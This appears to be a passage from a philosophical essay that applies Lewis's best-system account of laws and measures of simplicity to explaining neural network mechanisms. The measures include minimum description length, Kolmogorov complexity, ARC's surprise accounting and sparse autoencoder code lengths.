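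A law is then a law relative to a vocabulary. Schrenk accepts this but denies that it makes laws mere inventions, because nature still determines which patterns the chosen vocabulary reveals. He also argues that the laws of two overlapping vocabularies cannot contradict each other in the terms they share, because both have to describe the same patterns. But if people may choose any vocabulary, they may choose one whose only predicate is F, and "everything is F" then wins the competition for best system. They can rule it out only by appealing to what they want laws for.

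Lewis required the best system to be entirely true, but another revision lets it include laws with exceptions, an idea Schrenk credits to David Braddon-Mitchell's "Lossy Laws" (2001). Schrenk imagines that the usual law of electric force fails for one nanosecond in a sphere one nanometre across, although nothing else distinguishes that place from others. With an added clause exempting that place, the law might still be simple and strong enough to stay in the best system. Lewis had suggested as much in 1973.

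We could also leave the clause out. *Humeanism and Exceptions in the Fundamental Laws of Physics* treats laws as algorithms for compressing data and distinguishes lossless compression, which recovers the original exactly, from lossy compression, which allows small errors to make the file shorter. On this view, a law with exceptions is like a compressed photograph with blemishes, in that it is false in a few places but its brevity makes up for the errors.

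### Whether scientists trade strength for simplicity

Bielińska (2026) writes in *Is the Best System Account of laws of nature really compatible with scientific practice?* that many philosophers think Lewis's account reflects scientific practice particularly well. James Woodward disagrees, and Hicks builds on two of his arguments.

One objection is that the best system is weak unless it includes initial conditions, many of which seem accidental. Newton's laws, for example, imply very little about where the planets will be unless we also know their positions and velocities at some earlier time. Lewis partly answered this objection by allowing particular facts into the system but counting only its regularities as laws. But Hicks gives examples that are harder to dismiss. One is that distant regions of the early universe were in thermal equilibrium although no causal process connected them.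 This would have made a simple and very informative law, yet cosmologists treated it as something to explain until inflationary models did so in the 1980s.

Woodward and John Roberts also argue that scientists do not give up strength to gain simplicity. Hicks points out that general relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity even though it was considerably more complicated. In his view, scientists first look for the strongest and most accurate theories, and use simplicity only to choose among those that do equally well. For example, simplicity helps in choosing between the models of Tycho Brahe and Copernicus, which observation could not distinguish.

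Linnemann and Michels (2025), in *Laws of Nature as Results of a Trade-Off*, find support for Roberts and Woodward in an example from automated scientific discovery, where the choice of theory depends on a threshold for a single virtue. They also use the example to rethink what the trade-off might be. Others have changed the account itself. Dorst (2017), in *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, replaces the balance of simplicity and strength with a standard centred on prediction, and Hicks requires that people with limited knowledge be able to discover laws by experiment.

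### Evidence for a law or what makes it a law

The dispute over scientific practice involves two uses of simplicity. On the evidential reading, the laws do not depend on how we describe the world, and a theory's simplicity makes it more likely to be true. Hicks describes an argument for this from Roger Rosenkrantz and Leah Henderson, which treats each theory as a family of equations that differ only in the values of adjustable numbers. Before seeing any data, we give each family the same probability and divide it among the family's members.

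Suppose a simple family has two equations and a complicated one has ten. If each family gets a probability of ½, split equally among its equations, each equation in the simple family gets ¼ and each one in the complicated family gets ¹⁄₂₀. If an equation from each family then predicts the data equally well, the simple family's equation remains five times as probable as the other.

Lewis's account is constitutive, meaning that a generalisation is a law because it belongs to the best system. *On chance and the best-system account of law* says that he defined laws as the consequences of the best system. On his account, someone who knows every particular fact about the world and has correctly identified the best system cannot be wrong about the laws. David Armstrong, who thought that a law is a relation of necessity between properties, would say that this person can be wrong, because the best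 system might include a regularity that no such relation supports.

Even on Lewis's account, real scientists can be wrong, because they see only some of the facts. Suppose a sequence begins 2, 4, 8. The simplest rule is to double each number, but if the sequence continues with 14 and 22, that rule is wrong. Similarly, the best system of the facts seen so far may not be part of the best system of all the facts. *How to be Humean* praises Lewis's account as a description of how physicists choose theories, but notes that no physicist starts with a full description of the world.

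Lewis's definition therefore does not justify expecting simple laws. In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, Chen (2025) argues that both Lewis's followers and his opponents should accept simplicity as a basic guide to what the laws are. In an earlier version (2022), Chen denies that this principle is redundant for people who accept the best-system account. Similarly, even if a network's mechanism is by definition part of the best description of all its responses, a researcher who has tested only a few of them needs some reason to think that the simplest description so far will fit the rest.

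### A best system for a neural network

Nobody seems to have published an application of Lewis's account to neural networks. The closest work is by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in data. They do not say that something is a mechanism because it is part of the best compression.

When Lewis's account is applied to a network, the particular facts need to include the network's responses to interventions, because its outputs and activations are not enough. If outputs were the only facts, every network that sorted perfectly would count as running the sorting algorithm that was shortest to write down, whatever happened inside it. Activations from ordinary runs fit both readings of P and Q in the XOR circuit of Méloux and colleagues equally well, so the account would favour the shorter reading even if an intervention on P contradicted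 it.

Lewis would not have allowed this in physics. *On chance and the best-system account of law* describes his facts as local ones that involve no possibilities, dispositions or causes, and he used laws to explain causation. The result of a completed intervention is a fact of this kind, but how a network would respond to an untried one is a disposition. If we counted only completed interventions, the network's mechanism could change each time a researcher ran a new experiment. It makes more sense to include every response in a stated set, tested or not. These dispositions aren't mysterious in a network, because the weights and the rule for running them determine every response. There is also a precedent in philosophy: Kimpton-Nye's *Humean Laws in an unHumean World* combines the best-system account with irreducibly dispositional properties.

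Strength is easier to measure in a network than in the universe. The truth table for a function of two Boolean inputs has four rows, each with an output of 0 or 1, so there are 16 such functions. "The output is 0 when the inputs are equal" fixes two rows and rules out 12 functions. "The output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ" fixes all four rows and rules out 15. We can extend the count to interventions by adding a row for each one. The number of rows soon becomes enormous, but on a digital computer it is finite, so Hicks's problem of comparing infinite sets of worlds does not arise.

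Woodward's problem of initial conditions also has little force for networks. The input serves as the initial conditions and the weights stay the same across inputs, so we can judge an explanation by what it implies given an input.

Simplicity corresponds to the length of the explanation, which researchers can measure in bits. The full set of weights, with the rule for running them, corresponds to the exhaustive list of field values, since it is extremely strong but also extremely long. Woodward's other argument looks weaker in this setting. A physicist who found a complete and exact theory of the universe would be delighted, even if it was complicated. Interpretability researchers already have such a theory in the weights, and they would have to keep it if they refused to give up any strength. They could instead look for the shortest explanation that gets at least 99 per cent of the network's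 responses right. This sets a threshold for strength rather than balancing it against simplicity, but it still gives up some strength for simplicity.

The predicate F has a counterpart for networks. Suppose a record consists of an input, an intervention and the resulting activations, and F applies to exactly the records this network would produce. "Every record from this network is F" is then a complete one-line explanation of the network. The alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues hide complexity in a similar way, because a short algorithm appears to describe the network while all the detail is in the map.

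Lewis's remedy would be to decide which properties of a network are natural. Weights and the activations of single neurons are obvious candidates, because the network's own rule refers to them. But features are generally not single neurons, so allowing only these properties would exclude most of the explanations that researchers want to give. A better approach, based on Sider's reply about fractional charge, is to admit any feature but count the length of its definition in terms of neurons. A feature defined as a weighted sum of four neurons adds four numbers to the explanation, while one that needs a non-linear map with a million parameters adds a million, which is usually more than the short algorithm saves.

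This gives researchers a reason to penalise complex mappings without banning non-linear ones. Csordás and colleagues studied networks that store a symbol's position in a sequence in the size of a vector, where the definition is non-linear but short. It is less clear that definitions should start from neurons. Between two purely linear steps in a network, a researcher can rotate the activations and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any output. The rotated coordinates would then be as good a starting point as the original ones.

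A follower of Cohen and Callender could avoid this question by letting researchers choose a vocabulary and stating each mechanism relative to that vocabulary. This works well for the neuron in Méloux and colleagues' second XOR network that computes NAND relative to one threshold and NOR relative to another. As Schrenk would expect, the two statements do not conflict, since both describe the same activity levels. The approach is less attractive for Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps, because almost any algorithm would count as the mechanism relative to some map.

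Lewis's rule for ties resembles Joshi and colleagues' advice to report what the surviving hypotheses have in common. If the twelve mappings that fit the second XOR network were equally simple, only the one placement that all twelve share would count as part of the mechanism.

Explanations of networks also have exceptions. The claim that the single-stage networks of Gatmiry and colleagues sort lists is nearly true, but the networks make mistakes on runs of consecutive integers. Unlike Schrenk's exceptional regions, which differ from others only in where and when they occur, the lists that cause mistakes share a feature that a general clause can describe. The clause is worth including if it adds enough strength to justify its length.

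### What a best description could miss

Many researchers write as though a network's mechanism exists before anyone describes it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) characterises mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that networks have a human-understandable description that careful study can uncover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks contain mechanisms that act as implicit explanations of their behaviour. On this realist view, even the best description of a network could be wrong about its mechanism.

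Suppose a network has learned to answer a thousand questions by storing a thousand separate answers, and a short rule happens to give the same answers. The rule is the simplest description of the outputs, but the network doesn't use it. This case is a good argument against a constitutive reading that considers only outputs, but not against one that also considers interventions. Overwriting one stored answer would change the reply to one question and leave the other replies unchanged. A description in terms of the short rule would not predict that, so it would not be the best one.

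In physics, Lewis could deny that anything beyond the particular facts makes the regularities hold. This is harder to deny for a network, because its weights and the computer running them produce its outputs. Realism therefore seems right about the lowest level of description. But people who disagree about which higher-level description is correct still accept the same weights, so the realist needs some further fact that makes one of those descriptions correct.

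Training is the most likely place to find a reason to think that a network's mechanisms exist independently of how we describe them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as grown rather than built, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls for more work on how and why mechanisms form during training. If training forms a mechanism, it seems the mechanism must exist whether or not it appears in anyone's best description.

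But suppose two networks end up with exactly the same weights after different training. They will respond in the same way to every input and every intervention, so it would be strange to say that they compute their outputs differently. A realist might reply that their parts could still have different functions. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make noise, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. Likewise, a component's function might be whatever effect led training to preserve it. The two networks' parts would then be for different things, but the networks would still take the same steps.

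Training can still provide evidence about which description is best. If two parts of a network develop together and later change together, an explanation that treats them as a unit can predict this, while an explanation that separates them leaves it as a coincidence. A defender of the constitutive reading can add such facts to those the best system must cover.

The realist has a better case when a mechanism is real but rarely matters. A sorting network might have a small component that only prevents mistakes on fully consecutive lists, which are extremely rare. If strength depends on how often each input occurs, mentioning the component adds almost nothing to an explanation's strength, so the best description will leave it out. But ablating the component would change the network's output on a consecutive list.

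A defender of the constitutive reading could reply that the component is still among the facts, just as an accidental regularity is still true on Lewis's account. This is hard to accept if the mechanism is supposed to include every step the network takes on a given input. The defender could instead count every tested input equally, including the consecutive lists, and the component may well then belong in the best description. But the mechanism would then depend on how the researcher weights the inputs, which is the old worry about human standards. Lewis could only hope that such choices would make no difference to which system is best. In a small network, a researcher can try several weightings and see whether the best description changes.

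## Measuring how simple an explanation is

A clause belongs in the best description of a network if it saves more length elsewhere than it adds. Researchers need a numerical measure of simplicity to apply this test, but the usual measures can disagree about which of two explanations is simpler.

### Entities, bits and programs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits, such as features or logic gates. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write the explanation in a fixed code, given some background theory. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. On each measure, a lower value means a simpler explanation.

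Parsimony, which counts entities, is the crudest of these measures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that it is not always clear what counts as an entity, and that a very complex object adds no more to the count than a very simple one. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case, a network that stores an entire corpus in a single weight. If we turn the text into a string of 0s and 1s and put a point in front, we get one number between 0 and 1. A network with only this weight could hardly be more parsimonious, although the weight contains every sentence in the corpus. A penalty on large weights would not help, because the number is less than 1. Sparsity is also a count, so it has the same weakness.

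Conciseness takes account of the digits, because a code has to write them out. Kolmogorov complexity also takes account of patterns in the digits. Suppose one explanation refers to a single number with the first million binary digits of π, and another refers to a thousand numbers with ten random binary digits each:

| | One number with the digits of π | A thousand random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | 1 entity | 1,000 entities |
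| Conciseness, writing out every digit | 1,000,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Kolmogorov complexity | a few thousand bits at most | about 10,000 bits |

A program of a few hundred characters can compute the digits of π, but random digits almost never have a description much shorter than the digits themselves. The explanation with one number is simpler by parsimony and Kolmogorov complexity, but a hundred times longer by conciseness.

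*Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) explains that no program can take any string as input and return its Kolmogorov complexity. A researcher could try every program shorter than the best one found so far, but some of these would run forever, and no general method identifies them. A program that produces the string therefore gives only an upper limit on its complexity. Researchers can instead measure the string's length in a fixed code, which gives an exact figure but misses any pattern that the code cannot express.

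Kolmogorov complexity also depends on what the program has to generate. If it only has to produce sorted lists, insertion sort and bubble sort have the same complexity, because they compute the same function. To compare their simplicity, a researcher has to measure the algorithms themselves or require the program to generate their intermediate states too.

### A code in two parts

An explanation can be short because it predicts very little. The minimum description length principle deals with this by adding the cost of whatever the explanation leaves out. The best explanation is the one with the lowest total of

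L(H) + L(D | H),

where H is the explanation and D is the data. L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the explanation. L(D | H) is the number of extra bits it takes to recover the data exactly once we have the explanation. Lewis left open how to weigh simplicity against fit, whereas this code measures both in bits and adds them.

When D is a network's behaviour, it consists of the network's outputs on a list of inputs. If the explanation gives the actual output a probability p, encoding that output takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and an explanation predicts each answer with 99 per cent confidence and is right 99 times. The correct predictions take about 1.4 bits together and the mistake takes 6.6, so L(D | H) is about 8 bits. Listing the answers without an explanation would take 100 bits, so the explanation shortens the total description if we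 can state it in fewer than about 92 bits.

Abudy and colleagues used the same sum to select networks, so in their experiments H is the network and D is its training data. One task was to predict the next symbol in strings such as "aaabbb", where a run of a's is followed by an equal number of b's. The network with the lowest total took 139 bits to state, and encoding the data with it took another 1,529. A network selected with a common penalty on the size of weights took 460 bits to state and another 1,498 for the data. This second network fitted the training strings slightly better, but on new strings it sometimes gave the correct symbol a probability of zero.

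Sometimes the part of the code a detail goes into makes little difference to the total length. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm on 255 of its 256 inputs. A researcher can say that it runs the algorithm and makes one mistake, or that it runs a slightly different algorithm perfectly. Under Geiger and colleagues' theory, the network strictly implements only the algorithm that includes the exception. But they suggest that the simpler one may explain more, partly because it lets us say that the network misrepresents the exceptional input. Naming one input out of 256 takes 8 bits, whether as an exception in H or as a correction in L(D | H), so the two descriptions have about the same total length.

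When D also includes the network's internal states, L(D | H) has to cover every activation the explanation fails to predict. L(H) grows too, because the explanation now needs a mapping between activations and variables. Intervention results count as additional outputs and activations in D.

But if D includes every activation, the two-part code can be shorter for a copy of the network than for an algorithm. A sorting algorithm predicts a few variables and leaves most digits of the activations unexplained. Suppose encoding those digits takes 700 bits per list. The 36,864 attention weights in the sorting network of Urdshals and Urdshals take 589,824 bits at 16 bits each. If those weights were enough to predict the activations exactly, the code that uses them would be shorter than the code that uses the algorithm after about 850 lists. A researcher who wants an algorithm has to limit D to the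 internal facts that the algorithm is meant to explain, such as whether a neuron is above or below a threshold.

### Parity in different languages

The parity function shows how much these totals depend on the data and the language. It outputs 1 if an odd number of its binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

A lookup table for four inputs has 16 rows and needs one bit for each. A formula can instead combine the inputs with XOR. If we put each operator before the two things it combines, we need no brackets and can write "XOR XOR a b XOR c d". Its seven symbols come from an alphabet of five, so each symbol takes 3 bits and the formula takes 21, which is more than the table's 16. For eight inputs, the table takes 256 bits, while the formula has 15 symbols from an alphabet of nine. At 4 bits per symbol, the formula takes 60 bits.

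If the language has NAND but not XOR, the standard translation of "a XOR b" is "NAND NAND a NAND a b NAND b NAND a b", which has eleven symbols. Each input appears three times, so any formula used as an input is written out three times. The full formula grows to 71 symbols for four inputs and 431 symbols, or 1,724 bits, for eight.

| Inputs | Lookup table | XOR formula | NAND formula |
|---|---|---|---|
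| 4 | 16 bits | 21 bits | 213 bits |
| 8 | 256 bits | 60 bits | 1,724 bits |
| 16 | 65,536 bits | 155 bits | 12,955 bits |

With XOR as the basic gate, the formula is shorter than the table for eight or more inputs. With NAND, it is still longer than the table at eight inputs but shorter at sixteen. A researcher studying a network with eight inputs could therefore conclude either that it computes a rule or that it has memorised a table, depending only on the choice of basic gate.

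Much of the extra length disappears if the NAND language allows definitions. We can define a new symbol for XOR in eleven symbols and then use the 15-symbol formula. The alphabet now has twelve symbols, including two placeholders for the definition, so each symbol takes 4 bits. The definition and formula together use 26 symbols, or 104 bits, which is again shorter than the table.

Adding internal states to the data changes the ranking even for four inputs. Suppose the network has one node that is 1 when a and b differ, and another that is 1 when c and d differ. A table of both nodes and the output takes 48 bits. The formula "XOR XOR a b XOR c d" predicts all three columns. It takes 21 bits, plus one bit to specify which node matches which half, for a total of 22. A rival formula, "XOR XOR XOR a b c d", takes the inputs one at a time. It has the same length and gives the same outputs, but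 its second intermediate value matches the second node on only half of the inputs. Listing that node's values takes another 16 bits, for a total of 38. The correct formula is now the shortest description, whereas on outputs alone the table was shortest and the two formulas tied.

The code length of the hypothesis depends more on the researcher's choices than the code length of the data does. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* regards −log₂ p as a principled, non-arbitrary way to encode data given a hypothesis, but finds no clear guidelines for encoding the hypotheses themselves. Abudy and colleagues had to choose how to encode their weights. They write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator, so 1/10 is simpler than 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000. In binary notation, 1/10 has no exact finite form and would not look simple.

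### The invariance theorem

For Kolmogorov complexity, there is a limit to how much the choice of language matters. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, concerns universal languages, meaning those in which we can write any program. For any two such languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

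The proof works by translating between languages, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates with LISP and Python. We can run a Python program in LISP by putting a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of it. The shortest LISP program for a string is therefore never longer than the shortest Python program plus the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and neither interpreter's length depends on the string. The definition of XOR in the NAND language is similar, since we need it only once, however many inputs there are.

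A fixed constant makes little difference for very long strings, but explanations are often short. Suppose explanation A is g bits shorter than explanation B in one language. Translating them into another language can lengthen A by at most the length of one interpreter and shorten B by at most the length of the other, so A is certain to remain shorter only if g is greater than the interpreters' combined length. If each interpreter takes 300 bits, g has to be more than 600, but the table and the XOR formula in the parity example with eight inputs differ by only 196 bits.

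Kolmogorov expected the constant to be in the hundreds of bits for reasonable languages, rather than the tens of thousands (quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, 2008). Even hundreds of bits would be too many for the small circuits of Méloux and colleagues. The theorem also doesn't require a language to be reasonable, and *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large.

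An unreasonable language is easy to build. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes one that matches an ordinary language except that a very short program stands for a chosen long one, so whatever the long program generates has a very short description. For this reason, *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences.

The theorem is still useful when the difference in length between two explanations is large. An algorithm of a few thousand bits will be shorter than 589,824 bits of weights in any language programmers normally use. But insertion sort and bubble sort are both short programs, and a difference of a few dozen bits between them could easily reverse in another language.

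### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in ordinary induction. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

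Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, "green" is basic and the definition of "grue" mentions a date. If a community's basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, its members would define "green" as "grue if first examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so "green" would be the more complicated word for them.

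Researchers can face the same problem with a network. Suppose a network computes parity on all 200 inputs they tested, chosen at random from its 256 possible inputs. It might still compute the opposite of parity on the other 56. In a language with XOR, stating this exception takes about 190 bits, because we have to specify which inputs are affected. If the language instead has a single symbol for the function with the exception, that function needs no extra bits, and describing ordinary parity takes the additional 190.

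These two hypotheses predict different outputs, so testing the remaining 56 inputs would decide between them. But researchers can never test most of the inputs to a large network. Lewis could exclude "grue" because it is not a natural property. Goodman instead preferred words that people had already used in many successful predictions, which he called entrenched. Researchers could likewise favour variables that have helped to predict the behaviour of other networks, although the variables used in interpretability have a much shorter record of success than words like "green".

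### Including the mapping in the score

An algorithm can look simple because most of the complexity is in the mapping between it and the network. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes a criterion that includes the mapping in the score. He defines an interpretation as a pair of functions. One translates states of the physical system into states of an abstract machine, and the other translates the machine's inputs into interventions on the system. Counterfactuals that are true of the machine must have counterparts that are true of the system. Millhouse compares rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity.

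The criterion gives a good answer to Putnam's claim that a rock implements every finite automaton. To interpret the rock as an automaton, we have to specify and label each arrangement of its atoms separately, so the interpretation gets longer with each step of the computation. To interpret an electronic circuit, we need only a rule such as "a high voltage is 1 and a low voltage is 0", however long the circuit runs. The alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof are like the rock's labels, because they contain a separate entry for each activation vector.

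*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) responds to the same suspicion with a different test. It considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To use the waterfall, we would need one procedure to turn a chess position into a state of the water, and another to turn the resulting state into a good move. These procedures would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves, so the waterfall would contribute nothing. The paper therefore proposes treating two computations as equivalent only if we can translate between them with methods too weak to solve either problem alone.

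This test limits how much a mapping can compute, whereas Millhouse's limits its length. The difference matters because a short program can perform an enormous amount of computation. For example, a program that searches every line of play in chess is short but would take far too long to run. A mapping that used this program and ignored the waterfall would therefore have a low Kolmogorov complexity. Millhouse's criterion can still handle this case because, as he explains in a note to *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), it measures the length of an interpretation relative to the complexity of the abstract machine. A mapping that contains the whole machine is about as long as the machine, so it does poorly by that standard.

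On Millhouse's view, implementation comes in degrees. He considered a cutoff for counting as a real implementation but did not endorse one. A network therefore implements some algorithms better than others, and two may score about the same. For example, the NAND and NOR readings of a neuron in Méloux and colleagues' second XOR network differ only in a threshold, so the lengths of the mappings give no reason to prefer either gate unless one threshold is much easier to write.

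One possible objection is that the mapping from a computer's physical memory to a program's variables can seem complicated even when the computer is plainly running the program. The operating system may scatter the program's data across memory and move it while the program runs. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* discusses cases like this from Joslin and argues that he overstates the complexity. This seems right where the computer keeps a table of the data's locations, because the mapping can refer to that table instead of listing every move. A network might also store a variable in different places on different inputs, and the same reply would work if a short rule determined the location.

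Millhouse wanted to distinguish between interpretations objectively, but his criterion still depends on a reference language, and the invariance theorem guarantees only that large differences in complexity will hold when that language changes. The criterion also depends on how we record the system's states. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* observes that finding the prime factors of a number would be trivial if numbers always arrived already written as products of primes. Similarly, a mapping is short if we record a network's activations in coordinates that already display the variable we are looking for.

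Millhouse's proposal is one of many attempts to restrict which mappings count, and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, thinks that none of them has clearly succeeded. He suggests judging computational claims relative to a way of labelling the system that suits the scientific context. He compares this to counting a pile of cards, which is fifty-two cards but one pack. On his view there is no single correct labelling, although simplicity and success at predicting new behaviour still help to choose one. This avoids the need for a universal reference language, but two researchers with the same purpose who disagree about a mapping still need a way to measure its simplicity.

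### Surprise accounting

The shortest description of what a network does may not explain why the network does it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that studies the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure for explanations of a particular network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines the total surprise of an explanation as

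total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is the number of bits needed to specify everything in it that happened to work out. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know those things.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. ARC compares several explanations:

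| What the explanation mentions | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so encoding each TRUE takes one bit. Specifying that the final gate is OR rather than AND also takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE then takes only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

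Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125. That increase saves barely enough bits to offset the 15.

The last pattern is that wherever the top half has AND, the bottom half has OR, and vice versa. Describing it takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Together, the patterns mean that the bottom half's output is always the opposite of the top half's, so one of them is always TRUE. ARC built the circuit by making a random top half, adding its negation and joining the two with OR, so there is probably no better explanation.

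With surprise accounting, we take the circuit as given and look for the structure that makes its behaviour unsurprising. This differs from finding the shortest description of the circuit's outputs, "always TRUE", which fits perfectly but leaves out the relationship between the two halves.

ARC compares the two parts of total surprise to the length of a proof and the strength of what it proves. In work on compact proofs, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. A proof that checks every input gives the best bound but is very long, while the shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0 per cent. Proofs that use more of the network's structure give better bounds for their length. But a heuristic explanation does not have to be a proof. ARC's explanation with only the final OR gate guarantees nothing, yet it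 removes more than half of the surprise.

On this approach, a lookup table can be a good explanation. If a network has memorised a set of facts and no other explanation of its answers has a lower total surprise, ARC accepts the table. If the network generalises, an explanation that takes this into account may have a lower total surprise than the table.

The number of bits depends on which alternatives we consider. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit because ARC treats AND and OR as equally likely. If all 16 functions of two binary inputs were equally likely, specifying OR would take 4 bits. Choosing the alternatives would be much harder for a real network, so surprise accounting has its own version of the reference-language problem.

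### Counting every program

The length of the shortest program is not the only possible basis for a measure of simplicity. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* proposes taking account of every program that computes a function. Each program of length ℓ gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, and the complexity of the function f is

−log₂ Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum covers every program p that computes f. If there is only one such program, the result is its length. If there are two programs of 17 bits, the result is 16 bits, and 256 programs of the same length together count as one program that is 8 bits shorter.

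This is because many programs contain arbitrary choices. A program that draws a room has to specify an origin for its coordinates, though any other point would work as well. Specifying the origin makes the program longer without making the room more complicated. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, uses the same weights. Suppose the only programs that fit the data are one 4-bit program that predicts 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict 1. The 4-bit program has a weight of 2/32 and the 5-bit programs have a combined weight of 3/32, so the method favours 1 even though the shortest program predicts 0.

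Neural networks involve many such choices. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 128 different neurons has 128! possible orders, and specifying one takes about 716 bits. Counting every version of the network removes the need for these bits.

According to a later note to the proposal, the new measure and Kolmogorov complexity differ by at most a constant that depends only on the language. But as with the invariance theorem, the constant can matter when explanations are short. In the parity example with four inputs, 120 different XOR formulas have seven symbols. Counting them all reduces the formula's complexity from 21 bits to about 14, less than the table's 16 bits.

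This result groups together formulas that describe different steps. The 120 formulas combine the four inputs in 15 different ways, with eight formulas for each. For example, some compare a with b, compare c with d, and then compare the results, while others take the inputs one at a time. If a network has intermediate nodes, researchers can use them to find out which way it combines the inputs. If we treat the 15 ways as different mechanisms, each has only eight formulas and takes 18 bits, so the table is once again shorter. Similarly, under the proposal, every program for bubble sort, quicksort and merge sort counts towards the simplicity of sorting. Before using the proposal to choose between those algorithms, researchers would have to decide which programs are versions of the same mechanism.

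## Short descriptions of activations, parameters and computation

A code length is the length of a description, and a neural network has at least three things to describe: its activations on a given input, the parameters (mainly weights) it needs for that input, and the computation that turns one layer's activations into the next layer's.

Suppose a layer converts prices in fifty currencies into dollars, and each price is in a single currency. The layer has one input neuron for each currency, multiplies each amount by a weight equal to the exchange rate, and adds the results. A short description of the activations might be "40 euros", and a short description of the parameters picks out the one weight that holds the euro's rate. A short description of the computation is "multiply the amount by the rate", which is the same for every currency. Describing the activations or parameters divides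 the layer into fifty parts, while describing the computation gives one rule with fifty constants.

### Describing activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to send a network's activations to a receiver. For each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. The receiver reconstructs the approximate activations with the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that stores a direction for each feature. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so over a long text it adds little to the message length per token.

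If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D features, and the strength of each takes B bits, the length per token is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D).

The term log₂ D is the cost of specifying which feature is active. For one layer of GPT-2, with 7 bits for each number, the formula gives:

| Description | Active numbers | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
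| The activations themselves | 768 | 5,376 |
| A separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last case, but they appear to have multiplied the 7 bits by the 1,999 bits needed to specify the feature, instead of adding them as in their formula. The autoencoder still gives the shortest description after this correction. They note that the comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, because it captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions are exact.

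Researchers usually prefer the autoencoder with the fewest active features for a given accuracy. By this standard, larger dictionaries keep scoring better, up to one with a separate feature for every activation vector in the data. Minimizing description length limits the dictionary's size, because each doubling adds one bit to the description of each active feature. With 65 active features, doubling the dictionary shortens the description only if the number of active features falls to 62 or fewer.

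The same trade-off applies to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10 per cent of tokens. An autoencoder could learn these two features, or three that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. The three-feature version is always sparser. If A and B are independent, it has 0.19 active features per token instead of 0.20, but it takes 0.954 bits instead of 0.938 to specify which are active. If A and B occur together on 9 per cent of tokens, the three-feature version takes only 0.598 bits, so splitting is worthwhile.

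Maximizing sparsity and minimizing description length can also lead to different features when concepts are hierarchical. An autoencoder could have one feature for birds and another for all other animals, with at most one active at a time. It could instead have one feature for animals and another that specifies whether the animal is a bird, which is needed only when the first is active. The second arrangement is less sparse but takes fewer bits, because the description can omit the bird feature when there is no animal.

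Ayonrinde and colleagues judge descriptions by length, but they also require independent additivity, meaning that we can understand a set of features by understanding each one separately. A code whose features all interacted might be very short, but nobody could keep track of the combinations.

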